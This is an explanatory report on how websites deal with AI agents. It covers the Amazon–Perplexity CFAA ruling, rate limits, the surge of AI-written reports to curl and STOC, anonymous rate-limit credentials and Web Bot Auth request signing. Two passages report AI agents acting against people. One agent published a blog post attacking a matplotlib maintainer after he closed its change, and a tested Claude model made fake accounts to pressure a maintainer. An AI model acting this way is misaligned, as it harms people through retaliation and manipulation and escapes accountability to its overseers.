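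The kitchen agent also raises a problem of intent, which the CFAA requires. Ines didn't know that her agent was going to Amazon, and neither did its operator, unless its staff were watching. According to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), Perplexity told the court that building a browser and responding automatically to users' prompts is not intentional access. That argument would be stronger for an agent that picks its own shops, but weaker if the operator had received a letter telling it to keep its agents off Amazon.

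Greater autonomy therefore doesn't automatically shift responsibility from the user to the developer. An agent can operate without close direction from the user or anyone else, so a statute that requires intentional entry may apply to nobody.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes against liability. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon unlawfully, its customers might have been guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant.

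The ruling treats the user as the one who enters Amazon, but it protects users less than it seems to, because it doesn't decide whether a user who brings a forbidden agent is authorised to do so. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users. *Van Buren* gives users a fair defence. In that case, a police officer ran a licence-plate search for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to search those records. Wu argues that a rule against a particular agent is similar, because it limits how a customer shops in an account she is certainly allowed to enter.

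Wu would replace the court's test with one based on whose task the agent is carrying out. A provider whose agent carries out the user's task would inherit the user's authorisation, unless the platform showed that the provider had used the session for its own purposes, such as a commercial data project. Comet and ChatGPT Agent would then get the same treatment. The platform doesn't see the user's instructions, so it might have to sue to find out what the task was, although Wu expects that it could learn a good deal from requests reaching its own servers. The test is also hard to apply when an agent misunderstands its instructions. If it opens Ines's order history for no reason connected with coffee filters, it is carrying out neither her task nor the provider's.

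Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, suggests that the ruling could give developers a powerful incentive to run their agents through users' own browsers and devices. Services have the most difficulty telling these agents apart from their users. An agent that contacts the site from its operator's servers is easier to recognise, and its operator now faces the greater legal risk.

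### What the ruling leaves open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court didn't reach authorisation or the $5,000 loss because it found no access by Perplexity. The court also left room for a different result if a developer exercises more control over its agent.

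The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although California defines access more broadly. Claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs, remain possible. WSGR Data Advisor lists trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server) and tortious interference, which can apply to an outsider who induces someone to break a contract.

A footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users' access through terms of service. A contract claim can succeed even when a claim under hacking law fails. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available profiles did not count as access without authorisation. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

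hiQ had itself breached the agreement, however. In Comet's case the obvious party to Amazon's terms is the customer. Amazon could sue Ines for sending an agent to buy a kettle, but it would struggle to show what the sale had cost it. It could close her account instead. Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon has done this to anyone for using the Assistant. Its reluctance is easy to understand, because a customer who shops through Comet is still a customer.

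When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, it showed people who sent Muse to the store a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to take Amazon out of Muse. Such a notice makes it harder for customers to say they didn't know the rule, but Amazon can show it only when it recognises the agent.

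### The argument over who may refuse an agent

Amazon's best argument doesn't depend on the CFAA. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and said that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A restaurant that doesn't want a delivery firm to take orders in its name has an understandable complaint, even if every order is genuine and paid for, because customers complain to the restaurant when the food arrives cold.

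Amazon also objects on security grounds, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replies that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, so the agent can use a password without seeing it. A shop can't easily check such an assurance, whether for Muse or for the many agents that may follow, some of them from little-known companies. In the Perplexity case, however, the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of cyber risk limited. It also found the claim that the Assistant made shopping worse rather abstract, since users would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user*, 2026).

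The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. Its brief argued that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The first point is hard to dispute. If an agent orders 40 kettles by mistake, the operator is usually in the best position to fix the fault, but under this ruling the CFAA treats the visit as the customer's.

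The lack of accountability doesn't by itself mean that anti-hacking law should supply it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in a brief, joined by Firefox maker Mozilla, that Amazon's reading of the statute would let companies veto how the public uses information on their websites. Comparing kettle prices is also unlike the conduct Congress had in mind when it passed the statute's 1984 precursor, after a run of computer break-ins. The House committee's report discussed *War Games*, a film in which a teenager hacks a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

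The brief also says that Comet keeps the user's Amazon password on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity, which is a good answer to one security worry. Its point that anyone can view most Amazon pages without logging in is weaker, because the dispute was mainly about what the Assistant did inside password-protected accounts.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were concerned about journalists and researchers. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) explains that journalists and researchers use automated tools to study platforms at a scale nobody could manage by hand, for instance to look for discrimination in advertising. Some of those platforms would prefer not to be studied. The legal theory against Perplexity concerned a tool acting with the user's consent on information the user may see, which also describes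 some of the research tools, even though buying filters isn't public-interest research.

The same description could fit accessibility software, which Wu includes among the tools that should inherit their user's access. An app that sends screenshots to a server and helps a blind customer through the checkout would work much as the Assistant does. If a platform can revoke permission for any tool it dislikes, that customer's ability to shop depends on the platform continuing to allow the app.

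Amazon and Perplexity also have competing commercial interests. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Wu points out that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Perplexity has a commercial interest in reaching those customers, but that doesn't entitle it to disguise its software.

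The two sides' strongest points are compatible. A platform can have good reason to know that software is using an account and who runs it, without having good reason to exclude every agent that competes with its own. An agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude, so a requirement that agents identify themselves would probably need to come with some limit on blocking them. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, whose full name includes the words "Access" and "Nondiscriminatory". The bill would create a federal framework for consumer agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some companies are making their own arrangements. Shopify has opened its checkout to AI agents, and OpenAI and Stripe have published a standard that lets merchants sell through them.

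### Agents with accounts of their own

Comet uses a customer's account, so Amazon knows whose account it is. If an agent has its own account, a site may have no obvious person to complain to.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, describes such a case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026, an agent with a GitHub account under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up some of the library's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

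Shambaugh couldn't tell at first whether a person had told the agent to publish the post. Someone who claimed to run the agent later contacted him anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared.

The project had two separate reasons for wanting human contributors. First, its maintainers leave some easy problems open, though they could fix them quickly themselves, so that newcomers can learn how to contribute. An agent that solves one of these problems takes away that chance to learn, however good its code is and however accountable its owner is. Second, the maintainers want a person who understands each proposed change and can discuss it with them. The agent's code could meet this second requirement if somebody took responsibility for it.

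GitHub's rule on machine accounts makes a person responsible for what the account does. But a maintainer can't tell from a valid email address who the owner is, and an owner who stays anonymous risks losing little more than a free account. Although the rule made a person responsible for MJ Rathbun's conduct, Shambaugh still didn't know who that person was.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it was testing, had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted.

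Fake accounts put pressure on a maintainer because several accounts making the same complaint look like several people. GitHub forbids this by limiting each person to one free personal account and one free machine account, but it can enforce the limit only if it can tell that the accounts have the same owner.

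## Human pace: rate limits and other limits on volume

GitHub's account rule is meant to limit volume by counting people. Most websites have no good way to count people, so they set rate limits instead. A rate limit caps how many requests or actions one account, address or person may make in a given time, and the site turns away visitors who exceed it.

Engineers often build a rate limit as a token bucket. The server keeps a count of tokens for each visitor. Each request uses one token, and the server adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request, usually with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests". If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r a minute, a visitor can make at most B + r × t requests in t minutes.

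Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) contrasts a person who makes one request every ten seconds with an agent that makes five in a second. Suppose each starts with a full bucket of 20 tokens that gains 10 a minute, and each request uses one token. The person uses six tokens a minute and never runs out. An agent that kept up that pace would empty its bucket in about four seconds, then have to wait six seconds for each further request. It could make at most 620 requests in an hour.

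The server keeps a bucket for each account, network address or API key, because it can't identify the person behind any of them. An office or a virtual private network (VPN) may put hundreds of people behind one address, so they all share one bucket. Mozilla (2026) notes that limits on each address are one reason sites end up blocking VPN users. One person can also have several buckets by holding several accounts.

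### The price of one more identity

If each identity may take L actions a day, someone with N identities may take N × L. The cap puts a price on each action but doesn't limit the total, because that person can always add identities. If an identity costs c and lasts D days before the service closes it, each action costs c ÷ (L × D).

Suppose a review site allows five reviews a day per account and takes ten days to spot and close a fake account (all figures here are invented). A firm that wants 10,000 fake reviews a day needs 2,000 accounts, and each account can post 50 reviews before the site closes it. A worker paid $5 an hour takes three minutes to open an account, which costs 25 cents, or half a cent per review. If an agent can open an account for 2 cents, the cost per review falls to 0.04 cents.

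Cutting the site's cap to one review a day would raise the price only to 0.2 cents, less than half the price before agents. It would also stop a customer back from holiday from reviewing two hotels and a restaurant on the same day. Asking for a phone number, which costs an attacker $2, works much better. It raises the price to about 4 cents with the original cap, and most honest customers already have a phone. A CAPTCHA also adds to c, but very little now that software can solve it.

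Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no rate limit on registration, so anyone could sign up millions of agents with a simple loop. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed at the end of January 2026. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner.

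The figure of 88 is an average, and a few people running such loops could account for most of the registrations. Agents on Moltbook could vote on posts and build up a reputation score, so a large fleet gave its owner influence. A cap of five agents per owner would have limited the total to 85,000, though people could have got around it by opening more owner accounts.

### An honest errand with 300 requests

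High volume doesn't always mean abuse. Suppose Ines wants a hotel in Lisbon with a cot, a late check-in and a quiet street. Searching herself, she would open about ten pages of a booking site and settle for something decent. Her agent opens 300, because reading another page takes it almost no effort. A firm that copies the site's prices, meanwhile, keeps the volume on each account down by spreading its work over 200 accounts.

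| Visitor | Pages an hour | Cap of 100 per account | Cap of 400 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | Gets through | Gets through |
| Ines's agent | 300 | Stopped | Gets through |
| Copying firm, 200 accounts | 18,000 (90 per account) | Gets through | Gets through, and now needs only 45 accounts |

Raising the cap to admit the honest agent also makes abuse easier, as it does with a bank's limit on the number of payments. No cap between the two would admit Ines's agent and stop the firm, because the firm can always keep each account below the volume her agent needs.

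Per-address limits cause more trouble for agents that run on their operator's servers. If 300 people's agents shared one address and the site applied the limit of 620 requests an hour to it, each person would get about two requests an hour. Cloudflare says it often responds to a known attack pattern by blocking all further requests from the same source. If that source is an AI platform, this could cut off every honest user along with one attacker.

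Ines means no harm, but the site still pays to serve her 300 requests, and she sees none of its advertisements. The site could offer agents a compact list of hotels and prices, which would answer her question in one or two requests. It could also deduct more tokens for a search that takes a lot of computing than for a simple page, or put its strictest limit on bookings, since a customer's agent has no reason to make more of them than the customer would.

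### When effort was the limit

Many institutions never set a rate limit because they didn't need one. Filing a complaint, applying for a job or writing a mathematics paper took enough time that few people did it often or without a reason. The effort also gave some evidence that the sender cared about the result. Agents reduce the sender's effort far more than the recipient's.

The open-source project curl has published unusually good figures on this. Its software transfers data over networks and runs in perhaps thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. In 2019, when expert effort was scarce, the project started a bug bounty to get more of it, paying people who reported security flaws.

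AI models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several ways to stop such reports. He added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026.

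Reports fell at first, though Stenberg cautioned in *Daniel's week* for 12 February 2026 that a change of reporting platform at the same time might explain the drop. Reports then rose again, although curl no longer paid for them, and this time most were accurate. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one day that month it received 18, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. In October it received about ten a day over a weekend and the days that followed.

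In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. This makes the problem harder because a project can discard false reports without harming users, but ignoring a real flaw leaves them exposed. Maintainers need hours or days to assess each report. At four hours each, ten reports a day would require 40 hours of work, or five people working full-time.

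In early November, curl received an automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which looks for flaws in important open-source software. The email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) points out in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had asked for the scan. By 14 November, the project had confirmed five of the claims as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. The email created weeks of work, but it would be hard to call this abuse, since the sender was identified and invited, and most of the reported problems were real.

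Submissions to academic conferences have also grown this year. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In explaining its new policies, STOC reports that two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year. ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions to 20,000 and then to 60,000.

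Besides the number of submissions, STOC's organisers worry that someone who has an AI model write a proof may not know the conference's standard, or understand the proof well enough to answer questions about it. Researchers in the field had mostly held back weak papers on their own, because they knew how high the standard was.

Job applications, complaints and public comments on proposed rules work in much the same way, but the recipients differ in how much they can ignore. An employer with 3,000 applications can read 200 and stop, which is unfair to the other 2,800 applicants but limits the workload. A firm legally required to answer complaints can't do that. Automated mass submissions predate AI agents. The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that one college student used software to send US regulators more than 7.7 million comments on net neutrality under made-up names.

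### Fees, quotas and queues

The simplest way to restore a limit on volume is to charge for submissions. Everyone pays a fee, but a deposit can be returned to people whose submissions turn out to be good. Suppose curl brought back its bounty at $500 and required a $20 deposit, forfeited if the report was wrong (again, invented figures). A careless sender with a 2% chance of being right could expect to earn $10 and lose $19.60 per report, and would stop. An expert who is right 60% of the time could expect to earn $300 and lose $8.

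This would have worked well against the false reports of 2025, but it does little about the accurate ones of 2026, because their senders would get their deposits back and the maintainers would still have four hours of work on each report. Somebody also has to judge what counts as wrong. On the figures above, Anthropic would have lost 40 deposits, or $800, mostly for reporting real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic would hardly notice that loss, but losing a deposit this way might stop a student from ever reporting a bug again.

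A fee large enough to pay for the review would be worse, because people who find flaws are doing curl a favour by reporting them and can publish or sell them instead. Such a fee would be worse still for complaints, because it would deter some of the customers the process exists to protect.

A quota limits volume without charging the sender. STOC now allows each person to appear on at most five submissions and requires every listed author to be human. At least one name appears on five papers in the public list. But a cap per author doesn't limit the number of authors. STOC's organisers had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies, and the list exceeded that range even with the cap. If the growth came mainly from people with one or two papers each, the cap hardly affected it.

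STOC's quota is hard to evade because an author who wants to submit a sixth paper needs another real person to publicly put their name on it. To make this work, the conference gave up anonymous submission, so reviewers now know whether a paper comes from a famous professor or an unknown student. A professor with eight students may also have to decide which of them can submit joint work.

STOC also restored some of the effort of submitting by requiring a 20-to-30-minute video for each paper, in which at least one author appears and explains the work. It treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The videos were due on 16 November, after the count of 1,665 papers, so the number under review may be lower. If the committee's 99 members divided up 1,665 videos of 25 minutes, each would need about seven hours to watch their share, but reviewers don't have to watch them. Most of the burden falls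 on the authors, including those who wrote every line themselves.

The curl project set a different kind of quota in October. Contributors may have only two pull requests (proposed code changes) open at a time, whether or not they used AI. They can open another only when one of the two is merged or closed, so the limit adjusts to the maintainers' speed. *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 explains that Stenberg would rather see each change done properly before its author sends more. The weakness is again that the limit applies per account. Someone with a hundred accounts could have 200 changes open, and a GitHub account is much easier to get than an academic reputation.

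Maintainers could instead give priority to contributors they know. Someone whose last ten patches were good will probably send another good one, and a stranger can't get that record by opening an account. This saves a lot of reviewing time, but newcomers wait longest, and volunteer projects need newcomers, which is why the matplotlib maintainers reserved easy tasks for them. It also gives attackers a reason to pose as trustworthy contributors. In 2024 a programmer discovered a hidden backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. A contributor under the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding it. With agents, building trust over such a long period takes less human effort.

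Some projects try to get more people to help with submissions instead of reducing the number of submissions. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He would also like to refuse trivial reports, but if curl declines to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, the reporter can appeal and another organisation may assign one.

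### Counting visits without knowing the visitor

Named quotas suit a conference, but few people want to give their legal name to every website that needs to count its visitors. Privacy Pass, a set of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a site limit visits without learning who makes them. It uses digital tokens that work like cloakroom tickets, each valid once. Cloudflare proposes using it for agents, with the agent's operator vouching for its own customers:

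1. Ines logs in to her agent's operator, which checks that she hasn't used up her allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. Her software makes up a long random number and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original, and the software then removes the disguise. The number and its signature make one token.
3. The agent attaches the token to its request to a website.
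4. The website checks the signature and looks in its list of used numbers. If the number is new, the site accepts the request and adds the number to the list.

The limit holds because Ines can't sign tokens herself and can't spend one twice at the same site. The disguise in step 2, which cryptographers call blinding, protects her privacy. In a toy version with small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which should leave the original number as the remainder.

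Ines's software picks 5 as its random number and 2 as its disguise. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer signs it and returns 28. The software divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they can't match the pairs, because a different number with a different disguise would also have reached the issuer as 7. Real systems use the same method with numbers more than 600 digits long.

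Issuing single-use tokens in large quantities adds traffic, about half a kilobyte per token with this kind of signature. Ines also needs separate tokens for each site, because two sites that received the same token could work out that they had the same visitor. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a draft standard that Cloudflare wants to use for agents, replaces these tokens with one credential. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, 2026) describes the procedure, which in outline has three steps.

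1. **Issue.** Ines's software obtains one credential, built around a secret that never leaves her side.
2. **Spend.** If a site allows 100 visits, the software picks a number below 100 that it hasn't used there. It combines this with the secret and the site's name to compute a tag. It sends the number and the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. Here the statement is that the tag comes from a properly issued credential.
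3. **Count.** The site rejects any number outside the limit and any tag it has seen before. Using a number twice produces the same tag twice, so the credential is good for 100 visits and no more.

Tags from different numbers look unrelated, so the site can't link Ines's visits into a history. Another site's name produces different tags, so she gets a fresh 100 visits there and the two sites can't match her visits by comparing records. Each site does see the number, which helps it slightly in telling users apart, because two visits with the same number and different tags must come from different credentials.

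ARC saves data and issuing time, but its proofs take more computation to check. In Cloudflare's measurements, issuing and checking for 1,000 visits takes a server about 0.74 seconds with ARC and 0.16 seconds with the faster kind of single-use token. The issuer and the site must also share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites that use Cloudflare.

Unlike either of these systems, a related design called Anonymous Credit Tokens lets a site cut someone off partway through an allowance. The credential contains a hidden balance, and after each request the site returns a new credential with an adjusted balance, without learning what the balance is. The site can deduct more for a suspicious request, or end the visitor's access by not returning a credential. This design slows agents down, because they have to wait for each new credential before making the next request.

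Anonymity also rules out some ordinary defences. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an IETF draft that applies ARC to automated agents, does not support lists of banned users or audits of what a particular bot has done, so a site would need another method to find out who sent 45 bug reports.

### Who hands out the allowance

The cryptography prevents Ines from making more than 100 visits with one credential, but not from getting a second credential under another name. Yun's draft explicitly leaves open how an issuer decides who qualifies, and the number of identities, N, depends entirely on that decision.

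Under Cloudflare's proposal, the agent's operator decides how many tokens to hand out. If it hands out too many, the issuer could stop trusting it. That gives operators a reason to be careful, but they also want new customers, and when accounts are free and take a minute to open, one person can easily create many identities. People who run an agent on their own laptop have no operator to vouch for them.

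Apple has used a similar system, Private Access Tokens, since 2022. The device shows that it is genuine, so an attacker needs more Apple hardware to get a larger allowance. Mozilla accepts that this makes rate limits effective, but objects that if the system spread, access to the web would depend on buying expensive devices from a few manufacturers and accepting their rules about software. Mozilla's browser competes with Apple's, but that doesn't weaken the objection.

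Mozilla prefers a design called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Any organisation that can recognise something scarce could vouch for a visitor. Examples include a phone company, a VPN provider or a website where the visitor has an account in good standing. Each site, or a service acting for it, would choose which of these organisations to trust and exchange their endorsements for its own credential. According to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026), PACT was not yet running at the end of July 2026.

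To protect privacy, the site learns that one of its trusted organisations vouched for the visitor, but not which one. It must therefore give every newcomer the same starting allowance, and Mozilla concedes that in practice this allowance has to be set for the weakest source. Suppose a site accepts phone contracts, which cost an attacker $10, and email accounts, which cost 5 cents. With a starting allowance of 100 requests, attackers would use email, because each request would cost a twentieth of a cent instead of 10 cents by phone. To raise the cost by email to 10 cents a request, the site would have to cut everyone's starting allowance to half a request.

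The site can start visitors on a low limit and raise it if they behave well. This helps honest people who come back, but it also gives an attacker a reason to keep a few thousand well-behaved accounts in reserve. Ines may legitimately have a phone contract, a VPN subscription and three email accounts, which could get her five credentials. For most websites that hardly matters, because five credentials allow far less activity than thousands would. A vote or a ration needs a stricter rule, such as a credential that each person can obtain only once.

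Under PACT, Ines's agent could use her credential and her request allowance, and the site would not have to give the agent more requests than it gives her. This settles whose requests they are, but the site still has to decide how many each person should get. If the limit suits someone who opens ten pages, her agent will reach it before checking most of the hotels in Lisbon.

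## Identifying the software: signed requests from agents

A booking site might let Ines's agent open 300 pages if the site knew which company ran the agent and had dealt with that company before. To recognize the company, the site needs evidence of whose agent sent each request, but that evidence doesn't have to identify Ines.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for using a cryptographic signature as evidence of which software sent a request. An IETF working group is building it on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests.

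### Why names and address lists fall short

Sites have long recognised bots by the User-Agent string, but any program can send any string, so an impostor can copy a well-known crawler's name with one line of code. The string also causes problems for honest agents. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running in the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if it is also trying to identify itself as an agent.

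Network addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address the request came from. But addresses are reassigned, so lists of them go out of date, and a site may keep blocking an address after someone new has rented it. Nottingham (2026) explains in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a bot on rented cloud servers loses its reputation when it moves to a new address, and that it can also be penalized for what another customer did from the same address.

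Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that particular bots should not visit, but bots can ignore it. The file identifies bots by their User-Agent names, so a site may restrict a well-behaved bot because an impostor used its name.

A site could give each operator a secret password, but a thousand operators visiting 100,000 sites would need 100 million passwords. If each operator publishes one public key that every site can use to check its requests, a thousand keys are enough.

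### From key pair to verified request

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, wrote the protocol draft that the working group adopted in September 2026. If Ines's agent followed it when visiting the ticket seller, the procedure would go like this:

1. The operator makes a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a standard location on its own domain.
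2. The agent prepares a request to the seller. It lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, and adds a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The agent signs all of this with the secret key. It sends the signature with the request, along with the address of the directory.
4. The seller fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the key that matches the identifier.
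5. The seller rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part on the way.

The seller and the operator need no earlier contact. A simplified request to view a seat might carry these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The seller's domain | Use of the signature at another site |
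| Method and path (optional) | View, seat 14 | Use for a different action or page on the same site |
| Directory address | The operator's domain | Swapping in another operator's name after signing |
| Created | 10:00:00 | Passing off an old signature as a new one |
| Expires | 10:01:00 | Replay of a copied request after that minute |
| Key identifier | A fingerprint of the public key | Confusion when the directory lists several keys |
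| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Use of a signature made for some other purpose |

An attacker can still replay a signed request until the signature expires. Encryption hides the request from outsiders, but an intermediary that handles it, or anyone who can read the seller's logs, could copy it. If the signature covers only the destination and the directory address, the copied signature works for any page and any action on the seller's site. For example, a signature made to view the seating plan could be used to place an order. Signing the method and path as well prevents this, but the content of an order, such as the number of tickets, stays unprotected unless the agent also signs a digest of it.

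The draft recommends that a signature last no more than 24 hours, which still gives a thief a long time to use a stolen one. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) describes an implementation whose signatures last 60 seconds by default. A service can also ask for a nonce, a random value that it accepts only once, but none of the verifiers Singh observed checked for repeats.

A careless service could also credit a request to the wrong operator. Suppose a scraper publishes a key in its own directory, and the ticket seller fetches and stores it. The scraper then signs a request with that key but gives the address of OpenAI's directory. If the seller looks up keys by identifier alone, it finds the scraper's key, confirms the signature and credits the visit to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the seller never consults them. The draft therefore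 requires services to store each key with the address it came from.

If someone steals an operator's secret key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its directory and wait for services to refresh their copies. The draft's sample directory lets services keep a copy for a day. Singh recommends limiting this to minutes when many operators share a directory host, because such a host will routinely remove keys.

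### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature leads to a domain, but the service still has to know whose domain it is. If the service already knows that a domain belongs to OpenAI, a signature that leads there is good evidence that OpenAI's software is calling. If someone registered the domain yesterday, the signature only lets the service recognise the same party next time.

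An agent with a bad reputation can move to a new address, and the draft has no measures to prevent this. Moving is very easy because the owner of one domain can create thousands of subdomains, each with its own directory. Per-signer rate limits would therefore fail in the same way as per-account limits. Signatures are much more useful for rewarding operators a site already trusts than for limiting strangers.

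The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, does not cover authenticating the agent's user, tracking reputations or telling people apart from bots that don't take part. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is human, automated or hiding something. A failed check doesn't always mean fraud either. If an operator's directory goes offline, services may be temporarily unable to verify any of its agents, so the draft advises them to treat "unverified" and "invalid" as separate results.

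### Declared, in-session and independent agents

Web Bot Auth works best for a declared agent that runs on its operator's servers. If Ines uses ChatGPT Agent, the seller can tell its requests from an impostor's, even when the agent's network address changes. But the same operator may serve thousands of other customers. If one of them is a reseller, the seller can't identify the reseller's requests from the signature alone, so it can only slow down all of the operator's requests or complain to the operator.

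TinyFish notes that an operator could use one key both for its own crawler and for errands on behalf of thousands of people, and a site couldn't use the signature to tell the two apart. Operators can avoid this by using separate keys and directories for separate products, and they could also publish more about each one. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card", a file in which an operator can give the agent's name, a contact address, its purpose, the request rate to expect and whether users trigger its visits. A registry is a list of addresses where sites can find such cards, and anyone may run one. The operator writes its own card, so its signature doesn't prove that the stated purpose is true. The contact address is probably the most useful entry, because a site with a problem would know where to write.

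Signing requests is harder for an agent that runs inside Ines's own browser. If the operator put the same secret key in every copy of the browser, someone would extract it and sign as the operator. If each copy had its own key, sites could use the key to track Ines, and the draft warns against tying keys to individuals. The operator's servers could instead keep the key and sign each request for the browser. That would suit a product like Comet, whose Assistant already contacts Perplexity's servers at every step. The browser would also have to leave requests from Ines's own clicks unsigned.

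Engineers can solve these problems, but the operator also needs a reason to solve them. A signature would have made Comet easier for Amazon to block. An operator in Perplexity's position gains nothing by signing unless sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. If it doesn't sign, the site must again guess from pointer movements and typing whether the visitor is an agent.

An independent agent could sign too. Whoever ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, could have published a key on a cheap domain without giving a name. GitHub would then have known that the same key holder kept coming back, but not who it was. Shambaugh would have learned even less, because the signature goes to GitHub's servers and not to the people who read what the agent posts there. Someone else would still have to establish who is accountable for this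 kind of agent.

Some requests pass through two companies' software. In one of the draft's examples, an agent uses another company's remote browser, and both sign the request. The site can verify each signature, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's, which records that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. The signatures don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or that a person authorised either of them.

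### Who signs and who checks

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. By August 2026, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, also signed requests by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were checking signatures. These three companies handle traffic for many websites, so a site can benefit from the checks without writing any code. Lumar, which audits websites, still called the technique niche on the open web.

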